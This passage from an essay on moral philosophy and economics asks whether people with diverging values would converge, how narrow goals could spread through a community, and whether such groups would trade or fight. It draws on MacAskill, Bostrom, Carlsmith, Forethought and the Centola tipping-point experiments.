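The correct morality might also be very strange. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who is buying her partner a birthday present but suspects that, after countless years of reflection, she would see no reason to favour her partner over a stranger. She would probably buy the present anyway. They distinguish wanting particular good things from wanting whatever turns out to be best. A carer, for example, usually wants her patients to recover, but she may have no wish to find out whether something else matters more.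 Moorhouse and MacAskill think few people today are strongly moved by a desire for whatever is best.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or wants. According to the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another, for you, if you prefer it. If each person wants above all to avoid their own starvation, their views about which outcomes are better clearly won't converge. A more plausible version appeals to what you would prefer after ideal reflection. On this version, people would converge only if their idealised preferences coincided, and there is no independent moral fact to make them coincide.

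The groups could differ on a great many points, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "free parameters". To converge, even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom they quote, saw no distinctive quality common to the pleasures of satisfying a thirst, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy. People can also reflect in different ways. One person might give up a strong intuition for a simpler theory while another keeps the intuition, without either making a mistake about facts or logic.

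This is a good argument against expecting complete agreement, but how much the remaining disagreement matters depends on what people are deciding. Two utilitarians who wanted to fill the galaxy with different kinds of bliss might each think the other was wasting it, but in a settlement of a few thousand people they would vote the same way on nearly everything. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining between groups that still disagree, despite the danger that some groups would use threats.

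*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a 2026 essay, argues without relying on moral realism that humans would roughly agree on reflection. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what somebody would want if he were wiser, could learn any fact and had nothing to fear. The essay attributes much of the harm that dictators do to the demands of staying in power. Putin has friends, and probably people he loves and a sense of beauty that most humans would recognise. If he didn't need to hold on to power, he would probably want a world full of happy people living recognisably human lives.

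Several commenters thought this too generous. One suggested that a religious zealot might start by wanting sinners in hell because God wills it, come to see their punishment as simply part of a just world, and keep wanting this even if he lost his faith. The essay's author thinks such cases are rare among people with intact minds, but also accepts that humans may "radically diverge" as they reflect and change themselves. The makers' ancestors changed their children in this way, so the essay is less reassuring about the makers than about Putin.

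### Several moral endpoints

*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, a LessWrong post, discusses where reflection could stop. It defines a moral endpoint as a position from which no further progress is possible by that position's own standards. Facts rule out some candidates. If markets solve a certain problem better than anything else, people who pay attention to results will eventually give up the alternatives. The post gives the example of Chinese officials advising Cuba to adopt market reforms.

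Other positions are ruled out because they are incoherent. In the post's example, the ancient Confucian Mencius thought human nature was good, while Xunzi, also an ancient Confucian, thought it was bad. Confucians used the rites, a body of ritual and proper conduct, to bring people closer to an ideal. Combining the two views of human nature with two views of the rites gives four positions.

| | The rites should guide people | The rites are irrelevant |
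|---|---|---|
| **Human nature is good** | Incoherent, because it's unclear why the rites should overrule tendencies that are already good. | Coherent. The rites only pull people away from their good natural state. |
| **Human nature is bad** | Coherent. The rites move people towards an ideal. | Incoherent, because it makes people bad by a standard that no guidance could help them meet. |

The post calls the coherent positions "Confucian" and "Taoist", though it notes that real Taoism is more complicated. Science might show that one of them is mistaken about people. But someone who values self-expression above almost everything will tend towards the Taoist position, and someone who values perfection towards the Confucian one. If very wise followers of each could examine themselves and the world and still see no reason to change, reflection would have two endpoints.

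One reader reasonably doubted that the supposedly incoherent positions were incoherent. Mencius himself compared people's good tendencies to sprouts that need care, so someone can consistently believe both that human nature is good and that the rites help. Coherence therefore excludes fewer positions than the table suggests, which makes it more likely that several endpoints remain.

Some surviving differences would not matter. The post compares these to the colours of a flag, which a country could have chosen differently without becoming a different country. Others would matter enormously, such as whether people prefer the negative utilitarians' empty universe or one full of flourishing people. The post considers both preferences coherent.

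Another reader argued that people may never reach an endpoint, because their circumstances and desires will keep changing. If so, groups may not converge, since those in different circumstances could keep changing in different directions.

### Which disagreements facts could settle

Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) predicts, on the contrary, that people can eventually remove almost all moral disagreement by discovering facts alone, because most apparent differences in terminal values aren't really terminal. For instance, some philosophers think it matters to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway but not to create additional happy people. This view requires a real distinction between changing a life and creating one. That distinction may not hold if no deep fact makes somebody the same person from one year to the next, because changing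 the course of a life would then also create new stretches of experience that belong to nobody who existed before.

A defender of the distinction could answer that it matters morally even if it isn't metaphysically deep. Philosophical Multicore would treat it as another factual question whether that answer works, but the question looks at least partly moral.

The newsletter also classes the dispute between negative and classical utilitarians as factual, though the LessWrong post used it to illustrate disagreements that might last forever. The newsletter's author suspects that negative utilitarians have noticed that the worst human suffering far exceeds the greatest human happiness, and have wrongly inferred that suffering matters more in itself. If researchers learned to measure experiences and found that the worst agony is a hundred times as intense as the greatest joy, some negative utilitarians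 might agree to weigh both by intensity. Others, who believe that no amount of one person's joy can make up for another person's agony, could accept the measurement and keep their view.

The settlement could have disputes of both kinds. Suppose the makers use animals to drive their machinery and say that the animals feel nothing. If someone proved that the animals suffer, any maker who already thinks suffering is bad would have a reason to stop. She might carry on anyway, just as many people who say they care about animals eat factory-farmed meat, but she would no longer have a moral defence.

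The surplus pumps are a different case, because the maker who loves output knows that nobody will use them and isn't expecting a shortage. A carer tells her that nothing can be good unless it affects somebody's experience. Philosophical Multicore agrees with the carer's claim but lists it among those that no fact seems able to prove or disprove, and sees no way to resolve the dispute with the many people who reject it.

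People do sometimes change their minds about claims like this. The philosopher Peter Singer persuaded many readers, including the newsletter's author, that equal interests deserve equal consideration. But nobody has a good account of what makes such an argument correct as well as persuasive. If a carer talked the maker out of her love of output, it would be hard to tell whether the carer had corrected an error or only changed a taste.

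### What specialisation adds

Most people reflect by comparing general principles with their reactions to particular cases and revising whichever seems less secure. Ordinary people have a reasonable chance of understanding each other because many of their reactions are alike. Parents who breed children for a calling could change the reactions themselves. If a carer and a maker who loves output both imagine a full storehouse after everyone in the settlement has died, the carer feels that nothing good is left, while the maker feels that something good remains. Each can then build a consistent morality around that reaction. More reflection might increase their disagreement, because the maker could come to see her remaining sympathy for clinics as an exception that her principles don't support.

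She might instead trust the carers' reactions, as a colour-blind person trusts others who say that ripe and unripe fruit differ in colour. But a colour-blind person can check this with instruments, or by seeing whether strangers sort the fruit the same way. The carers' agreement about the storehouse cases wouldn't show that they are right, because the makers would agree among themselves too. Even a realist would need some other reason to think that one calling perceives value that the other misses.

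How much difference specialisation makes depends on why anyone would converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider three possibilities. If hardly anyone would converge with anyone else, breeding makers only adds to disagreements that would have lasted anyway. If the arguments for the right view would convince even aliens, they should convince makers too. Specialisation is most dangerous if humans would converge with one another but not with aliens, because their agreement would then depend on a similarity that parents could breed out. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this third possibility less plausible than many people do, because they think shared human preferences are too imprecise to single out one best future. Those preferences might still be precise enough for the rougher agreement that a settlement needs.

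The order of people's experiences could also matter. In the discussion of *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, one participant gives the example of beer, which most people dislike at first and many learn to enjoy. People who acquire the taste and people who never do are both content with their preferences on reflection, and only their histories explain the difference. The participant suggests that good and evil might be acquired tastes too.

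Another participant replies that such differences last only because people fail to think everything through. He argues that ideal reasoners who receive the same evidence reach the same conclusion whatever order it comes in, because they reinterpret what they learned earlier. He also expects arbitrary new tastes to fade if they bring nothing of real value, as his own liking for prescribed opioids did. But ideal reasoners are only guaranteed to agree if they also start with the same assumptions, and the makers and carers don't. The makers' taste may also last, because they really do enjoy a full storehouse.

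With good enough technology, a maker could try out a carer's temperament for a year and then change back. She might conclude that she had been missing something all her life. She might equally decide that the year had clouded her judgement, especially if she feared that a series of small changes, each harmless by itself, could turn her into someone she would now reject. A carer who spent a year as a maker could also come to either conclusion.

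## How a narrow goal could spread through a community

If reflection doesn't lead the makers and carers to agree again, the settlement's path depends on whose values gain influence. The dozen or so makers who love output for its own sake might multiply faster than everyone else by having more children or copying themselves. They might win others over. Or they might stay few but get control of the steel, the energy or the rules.

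### Faster growth

Suppose a group makes up 0.1 per cent of a population and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. At the start there are 999 outsiders for each member. After *t* years of continuous growth, the ratio of members to outsiders is

(1/999) × e^(0.01*t*).

The group reaches half the population when this ratio equals 1, so *t* = ln 999 / 0.01, or about 690 years. For a long time hardly anyone would notice, because after 230 years the group is still only 1 per cent of the population. It grows to about 13 per cent after 500 years and reaches half less than two centuries later.

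Members may also give up the goal. Let *p* be the group's share of the population, *s* its growth advantage and *m* the yearly rate at which members abandon the goal and join everyone else. The share then changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *p*[*s*(1 − *p*) − *m*].

If *m* is larger than *s*, the group shrinks from the start. With an advantage of 1 per cent and losses of 1.5 per cent, a small group's share halves about every 140 years. If *m* is smaller than *s*, the group grows until its share levels off at 1 − *m*/*s*. With the same advantage, losses of 0.5 per cent would hold it at half. Children who can change their minds therefore limit how far a narrow goal spreads, and parents remove that limit if they breed their children never to doubt the goal.

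Copying makes this much faster. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, estimates that a population of uploads could double in days or less, since a copy doesn't have to grow up. If nobody else is multiplying, a group needs about ten doublings to go from 0.1 per cent of the population to half, so a group that doubled every week would need ten weeks and enough hardware to run the copies. Bostrom expects unlimited copying to push average income down until nobody can afford to copy themselves often. His example of fast growth among ordinary people is the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control and, according to a 1953 study he cites, averaged nine children per woman.

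The Hutterites' values encourage large families, but it isn't obvious that a love of pumps would. When a pump maker leaves steel in the storehouse, she isn't using it to house a family or open a mine. Her love of output helps her group grow if it makes her work longer and she invests the proceeds, but it holds the group back if she hoards the pumps.

Carlsmith draws a similar contrast in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. A paperclip maximiser wants resources to make something with them. Someone with better values can compete by copying it until the end and then using the resources differently. This doesn't work against what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, which favour growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. If burning a galaxy gets the locusts to the next one slightly sooner, they will burn it, while anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else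 has a reason not to. A goal of growth for its own sake is therefore more likely to spread by this route than a goal of pumps.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates two ways in which a population's average can change. Divide the settlement into groups. Let *z* be how strongly a group's members value output for its own sake, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *w* be the number of people the group has in the next generation for each member it has now. Then

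*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*),

where a bar marks the average over the whole settlement, weighted by the groups' starting sizes, and Δ marks the change over one generation. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance between growth and values, which is positive if groups that value output more also grow faster. E(*w* Δ*z*) is the average change inside the groups, with faster-growing groups counting for more. In words, the change in a community's average value comes partly from unequal growth and partly from change within groups.

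Suppose a tenth of the settlement loves output completely (*z* = 1) and nobody else cares about it for its own sake (*z* = 0). Over a generation the lovers of output increase by a fifth, while everyone else just replaces themselves, so *w̄* is 1.02. The covariance is 0.018, and the average *z* rises from 0.1 to about 0.118. But suppose the lovers' children grow up among carers and end up at 0.8 on average. The second term is 0.1 × 1.2 × (−0.2) = −0.024, which outweighs the covariance, and the average falls to about 0.094 even though the group that loves output is growing faster than the rest.

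Selection can act only on differences between groups, which moral divergence supplies. If every group valued output equally, the covariance would be zero, and unequal growth couldn't change the average. When growth rises linearly with *z*, so that *w* = *a* + *bz*, the covariance is *b* times the variance of *z*. In the example, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 when a tenth of people love output and 0.25 when half do.

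People who want present values passed on with little change can reasonably count this against divergence. But the argument applies only to differences that affect growth. Carers and explorers could disagree about nearly everything and still have families of the same size. Uniformity doesn't guarantee safety either, since change within groups can shift everyone's values at once, as it did in the village that followed its preacher into a feud. And the equation holds for any population whatever happens, so it can't predict how fast the makers will grow or what their children will want.

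### Persuasion and imitation

The growth formula also describes conversion. Suppose each lover of output would win over one outsider every 20 years when nearly everyone she meets is an outsider. This would add five percentage points to the group's annual growth and bring it from 0.1 per cent to half the population in about 140 years, even with no extra births. Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others, as Carlsmith mentions, and those are not necessarily the better values.

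People also imitate those around them without being given an argument for it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a committed minority must be to overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own pair's choices and didn't know how many others were playing.

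Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates who kept using a different one. Minorities of less than a quarter, the largest being 21 per cent, failed to change the group's choice. In these groups, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name by the end. When the confederates made up 25 to 27 per cent of a group, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it, and at 31 per cent the whole group did. In one case, a minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than one that failed.

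Participants usually chose the name that seemed most likely to match, judging by their last dozen or so partners. A model built on that rule predicted 80 per cent of their choices. Each person who switches makes the new name more likely to match for everyone else, so once enough people have switched, the rest quickly follow.

Centola and colleagues don't expect 25 per cent to be a universal threshold. A review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), gives estimates from 3.5 to 40 per cent, and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes thresholds as depending on how people think and who meets whom. It would take a great many makers to form a quarter of the whole settlement, but a dozen would be a quarter of a 48-person workshop and might change its habits long before anyone else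 had heard of them.

Still, a naming game is weak evidence about morals. The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another except that they were paid for matching. A carer who refuses to leave a patient for the sake of a pump has a reason that doesn't depend on what her neighbours do. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitments can add resistance. When they gave the people in their model a bias towards the established name, a committed minority needed to be only slightly larger to overturn it. But that bias is much milder than a conviction somebody would keep whatever the consequences.

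*Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* comes closer to moral conflict, because its model includes people who will never give up the old opinion and others who will never give up the new one. If enough people are committed to the old opinion, there is no tipping point, and adding opponents shifts opinion only gradually. The size of the minority needed to overturn a convention also depends on the convention's content. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) found that, in groups of language models, some names took a larger minority to overturn than others, and one set of groups dropped its weaker name without any committed minority. Moral norms probably vary even more than names in how hard they are to overturn.

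The experiment also measured only what people typed. A carer could learn to praise a full storehouse in public while privately thinking it a waste. Her children might take the praise more seriously, so a change in manners could become a change in values a generation later, but the experiment can't show whether this would happen.

### Control of resources and rules

A dozen families could come to direct the settlement without growing in number or converting anybody, because the same arithmetic applies to wealth as to people. If the makers start with 0.1 per cent of the steel and reinvest enough for their holdings to grow three percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they will own half the steel in 230 years.

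Bostrom distinguishes two ways for such a group to outcompete its neighbours. It may gradually take what they own until they die out. Or the neighbours may keep everything they own, and even their numbers, while their share of the population and wealth keeps shrinking. He considers this a disaster too, because the group, like Carlsmith's law-abiding sect, would waste most of what nobody yet owns. But carers in a settlement whose only ore field was exhausted would lose little if the makers grew rich by working harder.

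Wealth can also buy influence over rules. Bostrom suggests that a productive group might get governments to pass laws that unfairly favour it. In the settlement, a few makers on the committee that allocates steel might have more influence than a thousand in the workshops.

A narrow goal could take over an institution when nobody holds it personally. Carlsmith mentions the common worry that a powerful artificial mind is harder to aim at goodness than at clicks, because goodness is harder to measure. An assembly could make the same mistake without any machines. If it hands out steel according to how many pumps each workshop delivers, because pumps are easier to count than comfort at a deathbed, the settlement will make too many pumps, even if all its voters care more about the patients. The community's path would have changed a lot, but the Price equation would show no change because nobody's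 values have changed.

### Value erosion

Competition might also narrow everyone's goals, even without fanatics. Value erosion is the gradual loss of what people care about because competition rewards something else. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi credits the term to the political scientist Allan Dafoe.

Bostrom describes two ways a narrow goal could spread through a community. In the first, uploads learn to split minds into separate abilities and buy the ones they need from other firms. One firm does their arithmetic, another finds their words, and a third makes their personal decisions. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves are less efficient, and rivals gradually replace them. In the end there may be enormous wealth and intricate organisation but no conscious being to enjoy any of it. In the second, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work,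 because jokes, friendship, music and sport no longer help anybody compete.

People don't live like that now, and Bostrom thinks this is partly because their desires are out of date. They evolved to want sex and to raise children, not to directly want as many descendants as possible, so they use birth control and spend their wealth on other things. Humans also reproduce slowly, which has let the economy outgrow the population. People's desires and their rate of reproduction could both change.

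Bostrom considers the hopeful possibility that art and play would survive because they advertise hidden qualities, much as a peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy. But uploads wouldn't need to attract mates, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might prove its qualities more efficiently than a poem would. Some displays aren't worth keeping anyway, such as the ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, at which rival chiefs destroyed vast amounts of their own wealth. Bostrom argues only that past progress is poor evidence against either bad outcome, not that either will happen.

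Assadi gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Farming fed more people per acre than foraging did, so farmers usually won fights over land with foragers, who had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than foragers. Probably few people would have chosen the change for humanity as a whole, and nobody was in a position to choose. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, though such a future needn't be bad.

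Many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as tight limits on nuclear power. Assadi doubts that this freedom will last. Incomes are far above subsistence for now, but they can't rise forever on fixed resources. Technology also changes so quickly that competition hasn't had time to weed out institutions poorly suited to current technology. If technology stopped changing, competition would have time to do so.

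Assadi thinks three things could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that help their users compete but harm everyone in the long run. Separate powers could agree to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its rivals. The Andaman Islanders were in that position for most of history because farmers couldn't reach them, which is why some still live by foraging. In the settlement, carers who held an easily defended valley could keep their clinics open even if the makers outproduced them ten to one.

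Assadi uses these conditions to calculate a minimum probability for an evolutionary future. If that future is certain when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least the chance that there is no world government, times the chance that coordination then fails, times the chance that defence is then too weak. Someone who put each chance at 50 per cent would get 12.5 per cent, and someone more hopeful who put each at 30 per cent would get 2.7 per cent. Dismissing the possibility requires being very confident that at least one condition will hold, and few people have grounds for such confidence. A reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence will have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, while Carlsmith is surprised at how sure some people are about space warfare.

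### The case that competition favours cooperation

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the text of a talk from December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) argues that competition creates much of what people value. He is mainly interested in a world of many competing artificial minds, but he takes most of his evidence from living things. For example, there are a great many kinds of plankton, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. If competition always led to uniformity, one kind should have replaced the rest long ago.

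Millidge gives several reasons. Getting better at one thing usually brings diminishing returns. An organism that uses energy on one ability has less for the others, so specialising helps it. Each new species also creates openings for others, and, as in Dean's account of moral temperaments, a type that becomes too common loses its advantage. Similarly, as makers multiply in the settlement, pumps could get cheaper and nurses scarcer, so nursing would pay better. This would protect nursing as a job but not the values of nurses, because a maker might do the work well for the wages without caring about the patients.

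He then argues that competition also produces kindness. A group whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight among themselves, so people evolved affection and friendship, along with an anger at cheats that keeps others honest. Societies later turned these feelings into ideas such as duty and justice. He thinks this happens only when people have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, communicate well and remember how others have behaved.

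Moral rules also depend on limited intelligence. People follow a rule like "do not steal" partly because they can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. A mind that could always work this out might cooperate just as often, but it would have no use for the rule. Narrow goals also make cooperation harder. Millidge points out that an agent that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staplers have less to trade than two people who each want many things.

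Specialisation could weaken several of these conditions. Explorers who spend decades away can't easily keep track of who cheated whom, and enhancement could make one calling much more powerful than the rest. Millidge accepts that cooperation matters less to an agent that becomes stronger than everyone else combined.

Commenters on Millidge's talk raised a more basic objection, that cooperating with people isn't the same as valuing them. One pointed out that people readily drop habits that stop being useful, as he stopped asking his parents for lifts once he was older. Allies who cooperate only for their own benefit will likewise betray each other as soon as the benefit ends. He wants people in the distant future to still have friendships in which they care about each other for their own sake, but competition may reward only cooperative behaviour. Another gave the example of corporations,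 which have reputations and keep agreements, although a world of only corporations would be dead. A third observed that cooperation has mostly developed among humans of similar power, and that their treatment of other animals is not encouraging.

Someone, apparently Millidge, conceded in a reply that competition doesn't always produce goodness, claiming only that it can, as it did in human evolution, and also accepted that future cooperation might not include humans. This narrower argument is still a useful answer to Bostrom because it makes a world of identical drudges look less likely, at least while no one group dominates. But it gives the carers little assurance that anybody would still love music, or would nurse someone who could never return the favour.

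### Why fanaticism might be a handicap

Another weakness of a fanatical goal is that it is hard to pass on. A maker who wants the future to contain as many pumps as possible has to make sure that her children, her copies and any distant colonies want the same. She must check each of them, and avoid both experiences that might change her own mind and new ways of life that could change her descendants unpredictably. A rival who would be happy with almost any sort of descendants can skip these precautions and expand sooner. Some countries have gained lasting influence through colonies that later broke away. Carlsmith likewise counts indifference to value drift as a possible competitive advantage.

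Competition would probably favour people who keep their values moderately stable. It wouldn't reward complete indifference, because a family that changed entirely in each generation would leave nobody like itself. Favouring moderate stability is as bad for anyone trying to hand down kindness unchanged for a million years as it is for the pump fanatic, so this argument should only partly reassure a defender of close inheritance.

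The fanatic might try to avoid the problem by behaving exactly like her expansionist rival until the competition ends, then building her pumps. This works only if she can be sure, without using many resources, that she or her successors will still want pumps by then. Ordinary parents can't be sure what their children will want. Uploads might be able to, since Bostrom thinks repeated checking could make their copies nearly perfect. He is much less confident that anyone could predict how those copies would change as they learned or enhanced themselves. The handicap is therefore greatest for makers who raise children among carers and smallest for a clan of identical copies that never learn anything new.

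### What it might cost to stop the spread

To stop a narrow goal from spreading, Bostrom would change what competition rewards, for example by taxing the most ruthless ways of life and subsidising fuller ones. He thinks the most direct approach, preventing anyone from acquiring such a goal, would not be enough on its own. New goals can emerge from learning, enhancement or social change as well as from birth, so preventing them all might require a static society that bans experiments, which he thinks would itself be undesirable. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive now would gladly copy themselves many times and give up their leisure to get ahead.

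Like Hanson, Bostrom thinks a single region that held back would lose out to its rivals, so only a worldwide authority could do this for long. He calls such an authority a "singleton". It might be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced. He admits that trying to create one could produce a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Assadi shares this fear and quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who pointed out that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its subjects would also have no freer country to compare it with.

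An attempt to prevent value erosion might also achieve little. Assadi measures tractability as the probability of erosion if nobody acts minus its probability if people try to prevent it. People who expect erosion usually do so because competition has overpowered people's choices in the past. The same belief should make them doubt that another deliberate choice will succeed.

The settlement's chances depend a good deal on its neighbours. If it is alone, its assembly is already a small singleton and can slow the makers down without losing ground to a rival, though the settlement would have fewer pumps and perhaps slower growth. If a rival settlement across the valley lets its own makers expand freely, every limit the assembly sets makes the rival relatively stronger. The assembly would then have to reach an agreement with its neighbours, defend itself against them, or give up the limits.

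## Whether groups with different values would trade or fight

Neighbouring groups can reach an agreement without wanting the same things. A difference in values often makes agreement possible, since each side can trade away something it hardly cares about. But some values leave little to bargain over, and many bargains fail unless somebody can enforce them.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord starts with two children who swap packed lunches and are both happier, because each preferred the other's. He argues that people with different moral views can make similar exchanges, after which each thinks their own view is better satisfied. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who wants Paul to be a vegetarian, and Paul, who wants Greg to do more about poverty. Paul gives up meat, and in exchange Greg gives 1 per cent of his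 income to charity.

Moral trade is an exchange in which parties with different values each give up what matters less to them for what matters more. Suppose the settlement's makers work their draught animals to exhaustion, which distresses the carers, and the carers melt down old pumps for surgical tools, which distresses the makers, who value output. Resting the animals would be 2 points worse by the makers' values and 10 points better by the carers'. Sparing the pumps would be 2 points worse by the carers' values and 10 points better by the makers'. If they agree to do both, each group gains 8 points by its own values. Nobody has to compare a maker's points with a carer's, because each group only has to check that it prefers the bargain to the way things were.

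This can go wrong in ways that swapping lunches can't. The carers may not know whether the animals rest at night. Once the makers learn that carers will pay for rested animals, they have a reason to buy more animals and work them harder.

A small group with unusual values can get most of what it wants if others will sell those things cheaply. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He could acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because nearly everyone else would rather have his money. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect groups to keep differing about which places they value, how soon they want things and how much risk they will accept, even with far better technology than ours. Specialisation would probably widen some of these differences. For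 example, carers have patients who need beds this winter, but a maker may not mind whether her pumps exist now or in fifty years. She could lend the carers steel now and take back more of it later.

### Goals that can share resources

Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. Sometimes this is easy because one side needs only a small share. If most people would be content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, a minority of total utilitarians could take every other galaxy, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Sometimes the groups can make one thing that serves them both. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are blissful and wise. On a smaller scale, a pump that supplies the settlement's clinic gives the maker her pump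 and the carer clean water.

Sharing becomes much harder if both views are linear, meaning that twice the resources are always twice as good, and each has its own particular best use for them. Someone who wants as many identical pumps as possible, for example, has no use for a clinic's walls. Even a nearly perfect compromise gains such groups fairly little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes two people with linear values who each control a galaxy. If they found a design that gave both of them 99.999 per cent of the value they could get from each galaxy, they would only double what they had without trading. A hundredfold gain would require a design that was nearly ideal for a hundred different moralities at once.

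Groups whose values look alike can also have less to trade than groups whose values don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care most about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Annie can probably strike a better bargain with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship serves both gods. So the risk of conflict doesn't rise steadily as groups' values diverge. Two sects of makers, one devoted to pumps and the other to valves, might quarrel over steel more bitterly than either would with the explorers, who want little from the settlement except to be left alone far away.

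Bargaining early may help too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who are still fairly poor can get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of, so others can win their agreement with a small offer. Once they are very rich, they may want ever more of something else, and a share of the unclaimed ore fields that would have satisfied them earlier will no longer be enough.

Incompatible goals still don't make fighting a good way to pursue them. Suppose carers and makers each own half a unit of steel and dispute an ore field worth one unit. Both can spend steel on the fight, and each side's share of the field equals its share of the total spending. If the makers spend *a* and the carers spend *b*, the makers finish with

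1/2 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*).

In equilibrium, each side spends a quarter of a unit on fighting. They divide the field equally and finish with three quarters of a unit each. If they had agreed to that split without fighting, each would have had a full unit. Fighting destroys a quarter of their combined resources, which both sides regret regardless of what they wanted the steel for.

The groups may fight anyway. If the carers spend almost nothing on weapons, the makers can take nearly the whole field by spending very little themselves, so neither group dares to limit its weapons without some assurance about the other. In this case they lack a judge, or at least a clear view of each other's weapons. The calculation also leaves out people who would rather see the field ruined than in the wrong hands, and who will not be satisfied by any division of steel.

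### How many people should share power

Bargains depend on who has something to offer, so a community also has to consider how many moral views should be represented among those in power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) studies this question with a deliberately simple model, which it credits to MacAskill. It concerns a future where advanced artificial intelligence might leave a few people in charge, but the reasoning applies however power became concentrated.

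The model has four types of powerholder. Bodhisattvas are devoted to the correct values, which in the model means filling the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. Rivals want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Easygoers soon have enough and don't much mind what happens beyond the Milky Way. Destroyers want to ruin things on a vast scale or are reckless enough to risk it.

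Leave the destroyers out at first, and suppose that an auction distributes the resources of space. Easygoers bid up the price of everything nearby, so bodhisattvas and rivals buy the distant galaxies cheaply and divide them. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals of equal wealth, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value, and none if there are no bodhisattvas. Now let *p* be the chance that any one powerholder is a bodhisattva and *q* the chance that she is a rival. If *N* powerholders are independent draws from the population, the expected share is

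*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*].

The bracketed term is the probability that at least one bodhisattva or rival turns up. In Forethought's illustration, there is one of each per 10,000 people, so with 10,000 powerholders the term is about 0.86 and the expected share is about 0.43. Adding more powerholders can't raise the expected share above one half, because rivals are as common as bodhisattvas.

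A single destroyer reduces the value of everything to zero. If *d* is the chance that a powerholder is a destroyer, the bracket becomes (1 − *d*)^*N* − (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)^*N*, which is the chance of no destroyer and at least one bodhisattva or rival. These are the results for one destroyer per 100,000 people:

| Powerholders | Expected share without destroyers | Expected share with destroyers |
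|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | Almost 0 |

At these rates, the best number of people is about 15,000, which gives an expected share of 0.41. Adding people can do little harm while there is probably no bodhisattva among them, because there is hardly any value to lose, but once there probably is one, each new person mainly adds a risk.

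No one knows the true rates. Forethought guesses that between 1 person in 4 and 1 in a million is a bodhisattva, after allowing for how many people are committed enough, reflect in the right way and start from the right intuitions. If rivals are about as rare, adding powerholders keeps helping until there are somewhere between 100,000 and a million. Forethought's "wild guess" is that between 1 person in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million is a destroyer, and including destroyers in the model lowers that limit to about 10,000.

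Forethought gets similar figures by considering how powerful people might improve one another's thinking. Most of the gain from having equals who argue back comes with the first ten to a hundred people. A rare moral view with an important insight may also need a powerful champion to develop it, which could justify having up to 10,000 powerful people. Overall, Forethought puts the best number of powerful people at roughly 10,000 to a million.

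The estimated range leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the fact that coups tend to bring worse people to power. It also assumes that the correct morality is linear. The results depend heavily on guesses and on whether one person could destroy so much, which Forethought thinks is somewhat unlikely. For reasons like these, Forethought's best guess is that the right number is higher than the models suggest.

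Another caveat is that, in the model, any two powerholders differ about as much as two living humans picked at random, which may not hold for specialised people. A clan of 10,000 near-identical makers would count as little more than one random pick, however many votes it had. Breeding could also change how common each set of values is. If a tenth of all powerholders came to want unlimited pumps, they would be rivals in the model's sense, and the bodhisattvas' expected share of distant resources would fall from a half to about a thousandth. A community therefore gains from spreading power among many kinds of people only if few of them want unlimited amounts of what everyone else needs.

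### Goods that everyone values a little

Even a community full of rivals can cooperate if its members share some minor concern, because they can jointly fund a moral public good. This is something that many people want for moral reasons, but that none of them wants enough to pay for alone, such as famine relief for strangers or an end to factory farming.

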